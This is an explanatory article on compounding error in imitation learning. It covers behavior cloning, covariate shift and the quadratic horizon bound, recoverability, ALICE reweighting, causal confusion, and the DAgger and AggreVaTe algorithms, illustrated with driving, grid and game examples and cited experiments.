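# Expert Corrections or Learned Rewards: Two Remedies for Compounding Error in Imitation Learning

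## How small imitation errors grow, and the two kinds of remedy

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, usually a person but sometimes another program. It suits tasks that are easy to demonstrate but hard to write down as rules. In the classic case, steering a car, engineers record a person's drives, train a model to predict the steering angle from the camera image, and then let the model steer. But each steering decision affects the next image. A slightly wrong turn puts the car where the person never drove, and because the model has no examples from there, its next decision is likely to be worse. Researchers call this *compounding error*, in which loss grows faster than the length of the task because one mistake leads to more.

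One kind of remedy is to ask a live expert what to do in the situations the model actually reaches. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). The other kind uses only the original recordings to infer a score for good behavior, then trains the model through practice to earn a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) are methods of this second kind.

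### The vocabulary, in one car

At each step the car is in some *state* s, roughly its position and heading on the road. The *action* a is a steering angle. A *policy* π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The human driver is the *expert*, with policy π_E, and the model in training is the *learner*. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, on the road or in a simulator, and the *horizon* T is the number of steps in an episode. At ten steering decisions a second, a horizon of 100 is ten seconds of driving.

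A *reward* scores a single step, for example 1 if the car is properly in its lane and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a perfect driver's return over 100 steps is 100. J(π) is the average return of policy π. In imitation learning, the learner never observes the reward, since the recordings contain only states and actions. The aim is still to shrink the *imitation gap*, J(π_E) − J(π), the expert's average return minus the learner's.

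The value function Q^π_t(s, a) is the expected return from step t onward if the car takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The *advantage* of an action is its Q minus the average Q of the actions π would take in that state. Suppose 60 steps remain and the expert is in mid-lane, so that driving on normally has a Q of 60. A jerk of the wheel that puts the car on the shoulder for one step before the expert steers back into the lane has a Q of 59 and an advantage of −1. A jerk that leaves the car in a ditch permanently has a Q of 0 and an advantage of −60.

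### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

The simplest way to train the car is *behavior cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded pairs of states and actions. Training adjusts the policy to minimize the average of −log π(a | s) over the recordings, so the policy gives high probability to the driver's actions. For a continuous steering angle, a common substitute is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded angles. The learner does not have to drive during training.

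Around 1990, Pomerleau trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a modified Chevy van. It learned in about five minutes from images of 30 by 32 pixels while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a problem with this training: the person kept to the middle of the road, so no image showed how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to produce 14 extra views, as if from a misplaced van, and computed for each one the steering that would return the van to the driver's line. ALVINN then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. The developers of DAVE-2, a much later steering network, did something similar. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) gives the same reason, that data from the human driver alone is "not sufficient" because the network must learn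 to recover from mistakes. This method works when engineers can compute both what a displaced camera would see and what the right steering would be. They are in effect writing a small expert by hand, which isn't possible for many tasks.

Recording more of the same driving is a poor substitute for examples of recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a linear steering rule on a person's laps in the video game Super Tux Kart and counted how often the kart fell off a track that floats in space. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because most laps were alike and the rule learned nothing about recovery from them. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a draft textbook chapter that discusses the kart problem, puts the falls at about three or four per lap. It also explains that a linear rule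 is adequate for this track and that overfitting was not the cause, since the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error.

The problem is *covariate shift*, the difference between the states in the training data and those the learner reaches when it acts. Testing on held-out recordings cannot reveal it, because the expert produced those too. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other machines, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

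The shift can also occur in inputs other than the car's position. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes a car whose inputs include its own previous action. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the learner learns to predict braking from the previous braking. When it brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of its next input, and the car keeps braking.

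### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with average probability ε per step, measured on the expert's states. If its actions had no effect on later states, the learner would average εT mistakes over an episode of T steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behavior cloning is much weaker, with an error bound that grows with the square of T.

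The reasoning is short. Take an expert that always chooses the same action in a given state, and rewards between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's kind of state and the measured error rate still applies. Write ε_t for the error rate on the expert's states at step t. The chance that the first mistake falls at step t is then at most ε_t. After that mistake the training error carries no information about how the learner will behave, and in the worst case it loses every remaining step, which is T − t + 1 steps counting the current one. Adding up over all steps gives

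J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ ε_t = εT².

A learner with an error rate of ε = 0.001 at every step steers correctly 99.9% of the time. If the first mistake puts the car in a ditch for good, the chance that it is still on the road after t steps is 0.999^t, and the expected number of lost steps is the sum of 1 − 0.999^t from t = 1 to T. If the car loses only one step per mistake and then carries on normally, the expected loss is εT.

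| Horizon T | Steps lost if the first mistake is permanent | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |

Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss if the learner stays in the ditch after a mistake, but only doubles it if the learner recovers right away. At 99.9% accuracy over 100 steps, the first loss is almost fifty times the second.

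The losses from permanent mistakes are about half the bound because evenly spread mistakes come, on average, halfway through the drive. If all the mistakes come at the start, the losses reach the bound. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem called CLIFF, in which the learner errs with probability εT at the first step and never again. Over 100 steps, the learner has a 10% chance of going over the edge immediately. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but its expected loss is 10 steps, which equals the bound. So no better bound is available from ε and T alone.

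The growth eventually levels off because a car cannot lose more steps than the drive contains. At T = 1,000 the permanent-mistake loss is about 368 steps, which is some 75 times the loss at T = 100 rather than the 100 times that quadratic growth would give. *An Invitation to Imitation* recommends reading T as the effective horizon, meaning how long a mistake can keep doing damage, instead of as a literal count of decisions. Robot builders sometimes shorten this horizon on purpose. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding error is a common argument for having a robot carry out several actions each time it consults its policy, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same quadratic worst case to agents built on language models.

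The table assumes that ε stays at 0.001 as drives get longer, which is doubtful because longer recordings also contain more examples. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies the case where the learner's model class contains the expert's policy, the expert is deterministic and one policy serves for every step. In that case, the number of recorded drives that behavior cloning needs with the logarithmic loss given above grows only linearly with T. The analysis bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a whole drive, so in effect the per-step error rate falls as drives lengthen. The quadratic bound still holds for a given ε, but it doesn't determine how many recordings are needed to reach that ε. If the model class cannot represent the expert's policy, some error will remain however much data there is, and the worst case in the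 table is possible again.

### Recoverability

The ditch and the one-step slip differ in how much a single wrong action can cost, and *recoverability*, written μ, measures this. It is the most return that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on:

μ = max over s, a and t of [ Q_t(s, π_E(s)) − Q_t(s, a) ], with Q computed for the expert's policy.

In the ditch example μ equals T, because a wrong turn at the first step loses everything, while in the one-step example it equals 1. Despite the name, a *small* μ means mistakes are easy to recover from. The value depends on the expert as well as the road, so a driver who can correct a skid within a second gives a lower μ than one who can't.

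A small μ does not protect a cloned policy, though, because μ is defined with the expert taking over after the mistake, and in behavior cloning the learner stays in control. Ross and colleagues saw this in the video game Super Mario Bros., using a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, but the cloned policy often ended up pressed against one and stayed there. The expert could have freed Mario, but no demonstration showed how, so a recoverable mistake became nearly permanent for the clone. Similarly, a cloned driver could drift onto the shoulder, which the expert could leave in one step, and stay on it until the end of the episode. Its losses would be those in the ditch column, even though μ is 1.

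The remedy has to address the states on which ε is measured. Ross and colleagues proved that if the learner's error rate is ε on the states it reaches itself, rather than on the expert's states, the imitation gap is at most μεT. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 steps in 100, the figure in the benign column. With μ = T, the bound is εT² again, so accuracy on the learner's own states gives no better guarantee than before.

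### What each remedy needs

Imitation learning methods use up to three resources. *Recorded demonstrations* are drives the expert has already made. *Rollouts* are runs of the learner's policy, on the road or in a simulator, and need no expert. *Expert queries* are questions to the live expert about what it would do in a chosen state. Many papers group rollouts and queries together as "interaction" or "online" learning, which obscures the practical difference that a simulated rollout takes computing time while a query often requires a person's attention.

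| Method | Recorded demonstrations | Rollouts | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Yes | No | No |
| DAgger | Usually, to train the first policy | Yes | Yes |
| GAIL and IRL | Yes | Yes | No |

Behavior cloning uses the recordings and nothing else, so the learner never meets the consequences of its own steering before deployment.

DAgger runs the learner's policy, has an expert label the states it reaches with the correct actions, and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. If a car drifts onto the shoulder, for example, the expert labels the images recorded there with the steering that would return the car to its lane.

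GAIL and IRL keep the original recordings and add rollouts from the learner. They learn a reward that favors the expert's behavior over the learner's and train the policy to maximize it. Driving along the shoulder gets a low reward because the expert rarely does it in the recordings, and the learner has to learn by trial and error how to return to the lane.

Both remedies therefore expose the learner to its own mistakes, but one relies on an expert for corrections and the other on a learned reward. Spencer and colleagues regard live queries to an expert as impractical in many settings, since a person must supply quick steering commands without seeing them take effect. GAIL avoids these queries, but Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that its trial and error takes a great deal of practice, which is potentially risky on a physical machine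 and computationally demanding in a simulator.

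## Finding out why a trained policy drifts

A policy that predicts held-out recordings well but drives badly may need more recordings, a larger model, different inputs or a live expert. Some of these remedies take much more effort than others, so it helps to find out first which one is needed. The five checks below don't require the expert's time until the end.

1. Compare the held-out error with what happens in rollouts. If the held-out error is high, the policy has not learned the task even on the expert's own states, and drift is a secondary problem. If it is low, multiply it by the horizon to get the expected loss when each mistake costs one step, which was 0.1 steps in the earlier example. A car that loses five is either compounding its errors or making single mistakes that are very expensive.

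2. Add demonstrations, and plot rollout performance against their number. Steady improvement toward the expert means the policy was short of data. A flat curve, like that of the kart that kept falling off its track, means that more of the same driving won't help.

3. Enlarge the model and train it for longer. If the training error falls and the rollouts improve, the old model was too small or poorly optimized. If the error stays put at every size, the expert is probably using information the learner lacks, or choosing at random between equally good actions.

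4. Lengthen the task without retraining. If the lost steps grow much faster than the drive, the learner is not recovering from its mistakes. Success rates are a poor substitute for lost steps here. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, report that a form of behavior cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that takes about 300 steps, and 71.2% in one that takes about 700. A constant chance of fatal error per step would already bring 88.9% down to about 76%, so most of that fall reflects longer exposure. The figure dropped to 30.8% on a task of more than 1,000 steps, but there the robot had changed too.

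5. Have the expert label a few hundred states from the learner's rollouts. This measures ε on the learner's own states. If it is close to the held-out error, the costly part is the individual mistake (a large μ), and corrections will do little for the guarantee. If it is many times higher, the cause is covariate shift. With 300 independent labels, a measured error of 10% is accurate to within about 3.4 points either way. Neighboring frames are nearly duplicates, so the sample should come from many rollouts.

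### Three regimes of covariate shift

When the fifth check finds covariate shift, the recordings may or may not contain what the learner needs to correct it. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes on this basis, using realizability and the density ratio. An expert is *realizable* if the learner's model class contains the expert's policy. Otherwise the learner is *misspecified*. The *density ratio* is how often the learner visits a state divided by how often the expert does. If the driver is on the shoulder in 1% of the recorded frames and the learner is there 5% of the time, the ratio there is 5. C is the largest such ratio over all states.

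| Regime | Bound on the gap for behavior cloning | Remedy, and its bound |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: realizable expert | Goes to 0, because ε does | More data and a large enough model |
| "Goldilocks": misspecified learner, ratio at most C | The smaller of μCεT and εT² | Reweighted demonstrations: μ(ε + γ)T |
| Hard: misspecified learner, no finite C | εT² | Expert queries: μεT |

Here γ is the error in estimating the density ratio. The ε in each remedy's bound is the error that remedy minimizes, so it can differ from the cloned policy's ε on the recordings.

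The bound μCεT follows from the definition of the imitation gap, which sums, over the steps of an episode, how much worse the learner's action is than the expert's, averaged over the states the learner visits. Averaging over the expert's states instead changes each term by a factor of at most C. On those states the learner errs with probability ε, and an erroneous action is at most μ worse than the expert's. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, C = 5 limits the loss to half a step. C = 100 gives 10 steps, which equals the εT² worst case, so the middle regime only helps cloning when μC is smaller than T.

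The analysis of the easy regime assumes unlimited data, and the horizon-independent bounds for behavior cloning address how much data is enough. In the hard regime, the car ends up in places the driver never went, such as a field beyond the hedge, and no method of processing the recordings can recover the right steering there. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the middle regime is common in practice, but they did not measure how common it is.

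### Reweighting the recordings with ALICE

For the middle regime they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), which needs recorded demonstrations and a simulator but no live expert. It usually starts from a cloned policy and repeats a cycle. It runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the density ratio at each recorded state, and retrains on the recorded actions with the loss at each state multiplied by that ratio:

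average over the recordings of [ρ_π(s) / ρ_E(s)] · loss(π(s), a_E),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the frequencies of state s under the learner and the expert. The new policy visits different states, so the ratios need fresh estimates. As in DAgger, each round trains on the losses from all the rounds so far.

Reweighting matters because a misspecified learner has to make errors somewhere. Suppose the model class offers only two policies:

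| | Error in lane | Error on shoulder | Average on recordings (1% shoulder) | Average on rollouts (5% shoulder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1% | 20% | 0.30% | 1.10% |
| Policy B | 0.3% | 2% | 0.32% | 0.39% |

Behavior cloning picks A by a small margin. ALICE gives the shoulder frames a weight of 5 and the lane frames a weight of 0.96, so it picks B, which is far better on the states that A's mistakes lead to. If one policy were perfect everywhere, both methods would choose it regardless of the weights.

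Estimated ratios can be very large in states the expert rarely visited, so in practice Spencer and colleagues raise them to a power between 0 and 1, which they tune on validation data. They also analyze a loss that compares the states that follow the learner's actions with those that follow the expert's. For this loss they don't need C to be finite, but they assume that the learner can always return to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. In their example where recovery takes k steps, the guarantee weakens to order εT², while DAgger's is of order kεT.

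The paper supports ALICE with a proof. It does not show ALICE beating behavior cloning in an experiment, because cloning left almost no room for improvement on the usual benchmarks.

### Benchmarks that behavior cloning already solves

Spencer and colleagues used standard control problems, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with simulated legs. For each problem, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded 25 of its trajectories, and cloned them with an ordinary neural network. The table shows average returns over seven random seeds; higher is better.

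| Task | Expert | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 ± 164 | 4,605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 |

Cloning gets at least 90% of the expert's return on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for HalfCheetah, which put the clone just below the expert.) On Ant, the weakest case, it gets 80%, with a very wide spread. These tasks therefore belong to the easy regime.

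This weakens earlier comparisons on the same tasks. The original GAIL experiments, for example, reported poor results for behavior cloning, but when Spencer and colleagues repeated such experiments with stronger optimization and different model classes, cloning did reasonably well. A method that beat cloning in the earlier experiments may have beaten a badly trained baseline, so its win is not evidence that it corrects compounding error. The method could still need fewer demonstrations than cloning, since a test with 25 trajectories doesn't rule that out. Spencer and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with carefully optimized behavior cloning as a lower baseline and carefully optimized DAgger as an upper one, on tasks where the learner can't fully represent the expert.

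### The car that keeps braking

Training can produce a car that keeps braking because it was braking a moment ago. Suppose the driver stops once a minute and holds the brake for two seconds. At ten decisions a second, the minute has 600 steps, and the rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only at the two where the driver presses or releases the brake. Its error on held-out recordings is 0.33%. On the road, a car following this rule never changes its first action, so it either never brakes or never releases the brake. A trained network is unlikely to learn exactly this rule, but relying on the previous action lowers its loss at nearly every step.

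*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) attributes such failures to mistakes about cause and effect. In its example, two identical networks learn from the same drives, but only one is shown the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on, and drives worse than the network with less information. de Haan and colleagues produced the same problem in MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the inputs. The clones then needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the clone with the extra input had a lower held-out loss but also scored lower. They also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which a policy given the car's past path predicted held-out actions better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared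 with 3.4 for a policy without that input.

Spencer and colleagues reply that this is ordinary covariate shift. Confounding would mean that what people do when the light is on differs from what they would do if someone switched it on, or P(a | s) ≠ P(a | do(s)). They argue that the two are equal in these experiments because the recordings contain every relevant variable. With unlimited data covering every combination of light and road, a flexible enough clone would learn to ignore the light. They therefore attribute the problem to limited data or a misspecified model. The results in their appendix only partly support this. Adding the previous action made little difference on most tasks, but it lowered cloning's return from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, though the spreads are wider than those drops.

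I find the phrase "every combination" the crux.

Recordings hardly ever show a lit brake light when the driver has no reason to brake, so in practice the data cannot separate the light from the reason for braking. Both accounts imply the same easy test, which is to remove the suspect input and retrain the policy. If the held-out error rises but the driving improves, that input was the problem.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy automates this test. They train one network under random masks that hide some of its inputs, then choose among the masks by querying the expert or by running the policies. On Hopper, running the policies took tens of episodes, compared with about 1,500 for GAIL. But this version scores each mask by the true return, which an imitation learner normally can't observe, and the query version did not work on the Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from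 Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only the case where the previous action is the misleading input, which it calls the copycat problem. Its method needs no rollouts in training.

The disagreement is more substantial when the expert acts on information the learner cannot see. Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning then fails even with unlimited data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, illustrate this failure with a game of five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, while the learner sees only noisy feedback after each pull. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. If it treats that pull as the expert's, as behavior cloning does, it becomes 79% confident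 that the lever is correct. If it treats the pull as its own uninformed choice, its confidence falls from 20% to about 10%. In settings like this, the clone repeats its first lever indefinitely and is right in one episode out of five. Training on the learner's own rollouts, with or without expert queries, avoids this if the feedback eventually reveals the hidden information and the learner can recover from early mistakes.

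Rollouts may not be enough if the hidden factor changes after training. Tagor and colleagues describe a maze robot whose compass is affected by a hidden wind. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, but when the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass steers into walls. Their solution leaves the compass out, but it requires a known causal diagram.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, regard the problem as unsolved under either name. They add a small correction module to a fixed robot policy and train it on the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's. If the module also receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and must then learn the operator's whole behavior from scratch. They prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to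 learning the whole behavior, for any amount of data. In practice, though, the harm arises because a small module can't learn the whole behavior from a handful of corrections. Spencer and colleagues would say something similar.

### Does open-loop execution work by reducing compounding error?

In open-loop execution, a robot carries out several actions each time it queries its policy. If this helps because it limits compounding error, expert corrections in states the learner itself reaches should make it less necessary. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, from August 2026, tests this on a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a tabletop.

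The researchers wrote two scripted experts. One chose its actions using only the latest two frames, which were all the learner could see. The other also had hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements, to imitate human habits. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations from each expert, with the robot carrying out 1, 3, 6, 10 or 15 actions between observations. They then applied three rounds of HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert takes over. For each setting and round, one annotator marked where 50 failed episodes had gone wrong, 1,500 in all. The scripted expert completed the task from those points, and each round added 40 of these corrections to the training data.

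The corrections produced no noticeable shift toward looking more often with the expert that had hidden habits, and only a slight shift with the other expert. They mostly fixed missed insertions and bad screwing, but robots trained on the hidden habits still got stuck aligning the leg over and over. Two frames cannot show how long a pause has lasted or how many attempts came before, and corrections from the same expert contain the same ambiguity.

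Compounding error did matter when data was scarce. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the simpler expert did best when it carried out four actions at a time. The best number of actions changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations. The correction experiment covers only one task. The researchers also note that earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found a benefit from open-loop execution even with a fully observable expert.

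Giving the policy a longer memory had a larger effect. On a real robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with two frames of history succeeded in 50% of trials when it carried out two actions at a time and 75% when it carried out eight. With eight frames, it succeeded in 90% and 60%, respectively. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the 90% and the 75% are not clearly different, but a second real task showed the same reversal. In one simulated pushing task, however, longer histories lowered success substantially, and the researchers suspect causal confusion.

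## Collecting expert corrections with DAgger

If a policy makes most of its mistakes in states the recordings never covered, the direct remedy is to collect expert labels in those states. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, does this in rounds:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behavior cloning.
2. Run the current policy. At each step, the expert's action controls the car with probability β and the learner's action with probability 1 − β.
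3. Have the expert label every visited state with the action it would take there, no matter who was in control.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, including the demonstrations.
5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on validation.

The dataset stores only the expert's actions. The learner's mistakes determine which states get labels, but they never become something to copy.

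The mixture in step 2 switches between the expert and the learner rather than averaging their actions. Santana notes that the usual formula, βπ_E + (1 − β)π, looks like a weighted average of two actions, which could steer a car straight into an obstacle that one driver would pass on the left and the other on the right. In the simplest schedule, β is 1 in the first round, so that round only collects demonstrations, and 0 afterward. Another common schedule halves β every round.

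Validating a policy requires fresh rollouts and either a task score, such as the number of times a car leaves the road, or more expert labels.

### One round on a small grid

An agent on a grid of 3 rows and 6 columns starts at the left end of the middle row and has 10 steps to reach the right end. The expert moves right in the middle row and moves straight back to it from either outer row. Its four demonstrations of five steps each provide 20 labels, all "right", in only five cells.

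Suppose the cloned policy moves right in the middle row 95% of the time and slips upward the other 5%. Its data include no examples from the top row and no moves other than right, so it always moves right there too. After one slip, it travels to the far wall and pushes against it until time runs out. It therefore reaches the goal only if it makes five moves without a slip, which has probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

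Suppose we run this policy four times with β = 0, and three rollouts reach the goal in five steps each. In the fourth, the agent slips in the third column and spends its last seven steps in the top row, four of them against the wall. The expert labels all 25 states.

| | Demonstrations | Rollouts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Labels | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Labels saying "right" | 20 | 18 | 38 |
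| Labels saying "down" | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Different cells | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The learner disagreed with the expert in 8 of the 25 states, or 32%, compared with 5% on the expert's own states. Suppose that after retraining on all 45 labels, the learner still slips 5% of the time in the middle row, but now moves down from the four top-row cells in its data. Each slip then adds two steps, and the learner can slip twice and still reach the goal. It does so in more than 99% of episodes.

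Of the expert's 25 labels, 18 repeated what the demonstrations already showed, and the other seven covered four new cells. With β = 0.5, the expert would have brought the agent back down after about two steps on average, so the dataset would contain fewer repeated examples from the same wall.

### Why the old data stay in the dataset

Each new policy visits different states. In the next round on the grid, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the four rollouts slips. If none does, a policy trained only on that round's labels would have no examples from the top row, so it could forget how to recover, get stuck in the following round, and have to learn that again. Training on the labels from every round makes each policy fit the states that all its predecessors reached. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives this as the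 reason such methods avoid the oscillations that can occur when a policy learns only from the latest data.

### No-regret learning and the proof

The proof uses a repeated game from online learning. In each round, a player picks a decision, an opponent then reveals a loss function, which can change every round, and the player incurs the loss of its decision. The player's *average regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single fixed decision in hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever the opponent does. A no-regret method can still have a high average loss if every fixed decision does.

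One such method is *follow-the-leader*, which picks the decision with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. According to Kakade and Sun's lecture slides, *Interactive Imitation Learning*, the method's average regret after N rounds is of order log(N)/N if the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola.

In DAgger, the decision is a policy. The loss in round i, ℓ_i(π), is the average disagreement between π and the expert on the states that the current policy π_i visits. Retraining on all the data picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far, so DAgger is a follow-the-leader algorithm. With β = 0, the guarantee follows in four steps.

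1. Write γ_N for the average regret and ε_N for the average loss of the best fixed policy, so that ε_N = min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π). By the definition of regret, the average of ℓ_i(π_i) over the rounds is ε_N + γ_N.
2. The smallest of these losses is no larger than their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.
3. ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of π_i on the states π_i itself visits. If the loss is at least 1 for every wrong action, the error rate of this policy on its own states is at most ε_N + γ_N.
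4. Let the learner act for the first t steps of an episode and the expert for the rest. Raising t by one replaces a single expert action, in a state the learner has reached. This costs nothing if the two agree and at most μ if they don't. Going from t = 0 to t = T makes T such replacements, so J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μT(ε_N + γ_N).

As N grows, γ_N approaches zero and the bound tends to μTε_N. With μ = 1, T = 100, ε_N = 0.02 and γ_N = 0.01, the learner loses at most three steps per episode.

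With unlimited rollouts in each round, N must be of order μT, ignoring logarithms, to make the regret's share of the loss a constant. With only a few rollouts per round, the basic analysis requires N of order μ²T². Both requirements are very pessimistic in practice, as the experiments below show. The proof also assumes convexity, which does not hold for neural networks, so for them it gives a reason to expect DAgger to work but does not guarantee it.

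Letting the expert share control adds another term, because the labeled states then come from the mixture rather than from the learner alone. Even a small β matters over a long episode. At β = 0.01 and T = 100, the learner acts alone for the whole episode only 37% of the time. If β shrinks exponentially, this term and the regret become negligible after roughly the same number of rounds.

### What ε means here, and why it can stay large

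ε_N, unlike the ε of behavior cloning, is the error of the best single policy in the learner's model class on the states pooled from all rounds. More rounds reduce γ_N, but they do not reduce ε_N if no policy in the class fits the pooled data.

If the class contains a deterministic expert's policy, ε_N is zero. Lavington, Vaswani and Schmidt (2022), in *Improved Policy Optimization for Online Imitation Learning*, prove that DAgger's total regret is then bounded by a constant, so its average regret falls like 1/N. If the model is too small, or the expert acts on information the learner lacks, ε_N stays above zero. It can also stay high when the expert alternates between equally good actions, depending on the loss.

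Early rollouts can raise ε_N too. Suppose the first policy left the car in a field for half of each drive. The labels from the field stay in the dataset, and a small model may give up accuracy in the lane to fit them, even if later policies never go near the field. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, regard a small ε_N as a strict assumption because one policy has to do well on the states of every policy in the sequence, including the bad ones.

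The training error on the combined dataset gives an estimate of ε_N without extra work. If this error rises from round to round and a larger model doesn't reduce it, more labels of the same kind probably won't help.

### The 2011 experiments

In Super Tux Kart, where behavior cloning had stalled, the linear steering rule took a 25 by 19 pixel version of the screen as input. Each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among the policies from its rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because some of those policies were bad. With T near 1,000, the theory suggests about a thousand rounds even when μ is 1, so needing only 15 is a very good result. At five decisions per second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes of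 a person's time.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The learner used four linear classifiers, one per button, with 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen and recent actions. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels. The score was the average distance Mario covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner had full control after the first round and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that mixing in the expert's actions helped by freeing Mario when he got stuck at obstacles, which would otherwise have filled the early data with copies of one situation. But 3,030 was the best of nine decay rates they tried, so its lead of 50 is weak evidence that mixing helps. When β fell by only a tenth each round, DAgger improved clearly more slowly and was still improving when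 the experiment ended.

DAgger also beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN, a related method that mixes in a new policy each round. SEARN was unstable in this game when it completely replaced its old policy, which supports keeping old data.

The handwriting task was to read words one letter at a time, using the previous predicted letter as a clue to the next. The dataset had about 6,600 words, and the true letters served as the expert, so DAgger needed no extra labeling. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter, which is equivalent to behavior cloning, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is small because the feedback is weak, with only 26 of the 154 inputs depending on an earlier prediction. For the same reason, the version of SEARN that had been unstable in Mario did about as well as DAgger here.

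### AggreVaTe: counting the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell describe a learner driving near a cliff. If it goes straight over the edge, the expert's label for every later state is "go straight", which is easy to predict. A policy that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert almost perfectly.

Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on the expert's *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given action onward if the expert takes over right after it. For each training example, the learner drives up to a random step t, where the car is in state s. The car then tries some action a, and the expert drives for the rest of the episode while the system records the total cost Q from step t onward. The system adds the example (s, t, a, Q) to the earlier ones. A simple way to train the policy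 is to fit a model that predicts Q and then choose the action with the lowest prediction.

In the earlier car example, with 60 steps left, a jerk onto the shoulder lost one step and a jerk into the ditch lost all 60. Suppose the learner's model class contains one policy that jerks onto the shoulder 5% of the time and another that jerks into the ditch 1% of the time. DAgger selects the second policy because it disagrees with the expert less often. AggreVaTe selects the first because it loses an average of 0.05 steps per decision instead of 0.6. If the class also contained a policy that made no mistakes, both methods could select it. The extra information therefore matters when mistakes are unavoidable and differ a lot in severity.

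When the learner acts alone up to step t, AggreVaTe guarantees a gap of at most T(ε_class + γ_N). The bound has no factor μ because ε_class is already an average cost. Specifically, ε_class is the extra cost-to-go of the best policy in the class, compared with the best action in each state, averaged over all the pooled states.

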